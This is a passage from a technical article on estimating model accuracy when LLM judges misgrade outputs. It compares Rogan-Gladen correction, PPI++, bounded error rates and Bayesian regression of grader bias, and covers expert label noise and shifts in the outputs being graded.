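| Subject | True | Recorded | Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's rates for both | Rogan-Gladen, separate rates | PPI++ |
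|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |

In biology, the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with Qwen's rates gave a 95% interval for Gemma's lead of −49 to −19 points, although Gemma was ahead. Using separate rates gave an interval of −64 to +53, too wide to show which model was ahead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead with the same number of labels as the shared calibration, but its interval of +6 to +24 also missed the true value. An unlucky split may explain this miss, because all the estimates came from one random split of the questions, and PPI++ relies mostly on the calibration questions when the judge is this weak.

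Some of the judge's "errors" may also have been right. The judge was instructed to accept only accurate and sufficient reasoning, while the answer key gave credit for the letter alone. Rejecting a correct letter with bad reasoning would therefore count as a false negative.

As a warning sign, Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, with confidence intervals. Comparing q1 and q0 separately is a better check, because the difference in J can seem negligible even when the rates behind it differ. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the correction still gave Gemma a significant deficit. The interval for the difference in q1 alone excluded zero. In engineering, the judge had a higher q1 and a lower q0 for Gemma, and these differences partly cancel in J but add up in the formula for the shift.

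### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

With few labels, the estimated error rates can be far from the truth. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use maximum likelihood but restrict each rate to a range. The range could come from outside knowledge, but in their experiments they calculate it from the labels, as the interval that contains the rate with 75% probability. For the example's calibration counts, q1 would have to lie between roughly 86% and 93%, and q0 between 64% and 75%. These ranges narrow as more labels are added.

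The restriction reduces variance but introduces bias if a true rate lies outside its range. If each range has a 75% chance of containing its rate, and the two are independent, at least one rate will fall outside its range about 44% of the time. Shen and colleagues show that fixing the rates at slightly wrong values can still reduce the total error when data are scarce, because the reduction in variance outweighs the bias. With enough data, the unrestricted method has the lower error. Their proofs cover fixed values, not ranges learned from the same labels.

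In tests on toxic comments and unsafe responses, the method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly what 10% more data would achieve. A version that first grouped outputs by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%. The theory also shows that when failures are rare, errors in q1 bias the estimate most, because most outputs are correct. At a failure rate of 5%, a one-point error in q1 biases the estimate 19 times as much as the same error in q0.

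### When the judge reports no failures

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a case that the Rogan-Gladen correction can't handle. An AI agent took food and drink orders, and an automatic check was supposed to flag faulty conversations. The check flagged none of 100 conversations, though human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. If a flagged defect counts as a positive result, the recorded prevalence is zero, and the correction gives an estimate of zero or less for any check that beats chance.

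Zhang and colleagues conclude that when a check flags nothing, the true defect rate can't be inferred without independent human data. The estimate requires knowing the check's sensitivity, which is the share of faulty conversations it catches. If a check flags none of 100 conversations, its flag rate is probably below about 3%. If it were known to catch 90% of faulty conversations, the true defect rate would probably be below about 3.3%. If it caught 20%, the limit would be 15%, and if it caught none, there would be no limit.

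This check couldn't catch any quality defects, because it failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a hard-coded rule. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the LLM judge behind the check flagged suspected bugs in its notes on 125, but those notes had no effect on the final verdict. The grader therefore needs to be repaired, since correcting its score would not solve this problem.

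### Modelling grader bias directly

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, takes a different approach. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, fit a regression model that estimates the graders' biases and the quality of the evaluated models together. In simplified form, the score that a grader gives an output depends on

φ = β₀ + β₁(grader) + β₂(model) + β₃(grader, model)

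For pass-or-fail verdicts, φ is the log-odds of a pass, ln(P/(1 − P)). β₁ measures how lenient each grader is overall, and β₂ measures how well each model does after adjusting for that leniency. The interaction β₃ shows whether a grader is unusually lenient toward a particular model, such as one from its own family. The method is Bayesian, so each term comes with a range of plausible values. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes this as an advantage when data are noisy or scarce.

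The model can also include terms for the length of a response or the difficulty of a question. A hierarchical version treats individual graders as members of two groups, humans and LLMs, which helps when some graders have marked only a few outputs. Dubois and colleagues also use the model to explain disagreement. In one example, the graders seemed to agree very poorly, but agreement was much higher after the researchers adjusted for each grader's general leniency. All of their examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't measure bias in real judges.

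A judge can be about as lenient as the experts and still misgrade many outputs. The example judge passes 72% of outputs and the experts pass 70%, a difference of 0.10 in log-odds. Dubois and colleagues mention ±0.18 as a common threshold for differences too small to matter. Yet this judge is wrong about 16% of the outputs, because its 70 false negatives and 90 false positives per 1,000 nearly cancel. To measure the two error rates, the regression would have to predict the judge's verdict from the expert's verdict on the same output. Interactions between the expert's verdict and the model being graded would then show whether the same rates can be used for several models.

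### Wrong labels and unfamiliar outputs

All the corrections above treat the experts' verdicts as the truth. But experts might mislabel 5% of correct outputs and 5% of incorrect ones, about the rate implied by the double-marked competition proofs discussed earlier. If they calibrate the example judge on a large random sample from a model with a true accuracy of 70%, the judge's measured q1 is 88.7% and its measured q0 is 63.4%, even when the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. The corrected score is then 68%, the share of outputs the experts would have called correct.

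The error can grow when evaluators reuse those rates for another model. A second model with a true accuracy of 30% would get a corrected score of 21.9%, and the gap between the two models would appear to be 46 points instead of 40. More labels of the same quality would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

Experts and judges may also make the same mistakes, such as accepting a proof with a subtle gap, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is. If the experts only compare outputs with a faulty answer key, the corrected score will still reflect the key's errors. People also miss defects. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently check 80 of the ordering agent's conversations. One flagged 15 as defective and the other flagged nine, including eight that the first had flagged. Of the eight conversations they disagreed on, seven had real defects that one of them had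 missed.

Even perfect labels are of little use if the calibration outputs differ too much from the ones being scored. Lee and colleagues' method still works when the share of correct outputs changes, but it assumes that the judge accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones at the same rates as before. Differences in response length could break this assumption. Suppose a judge rejects 90% of short incorrect outputs and 50% of long ones. If half of the incorrect outputs in the calibration set are long, q0 is 70%. If 80% of a new model's incorrect outputs are long, q0 is only 58% for that model. With q1 at 0.9 and a true accuracy of 70%, the new model's uncorrected score is 75.6%, and the correction raises it to 76% instead of lowering it to 70%.

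Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for short and long responses and combining the results. That works if evaluators know which property matters and have enough labels in each group. With newer models, the relevant property may be how subtle their mistakes are, which is hard to measure. On HumanEval, for example, a calibration set built from weaker models' programs would have overstated the original tests' specificity for GPT-4. Fiedler acknowledges that the values of J measured on such a set wouldn't reveal the problem. To find it, evaluators need expert labels on a random sample of the new model's outputs.
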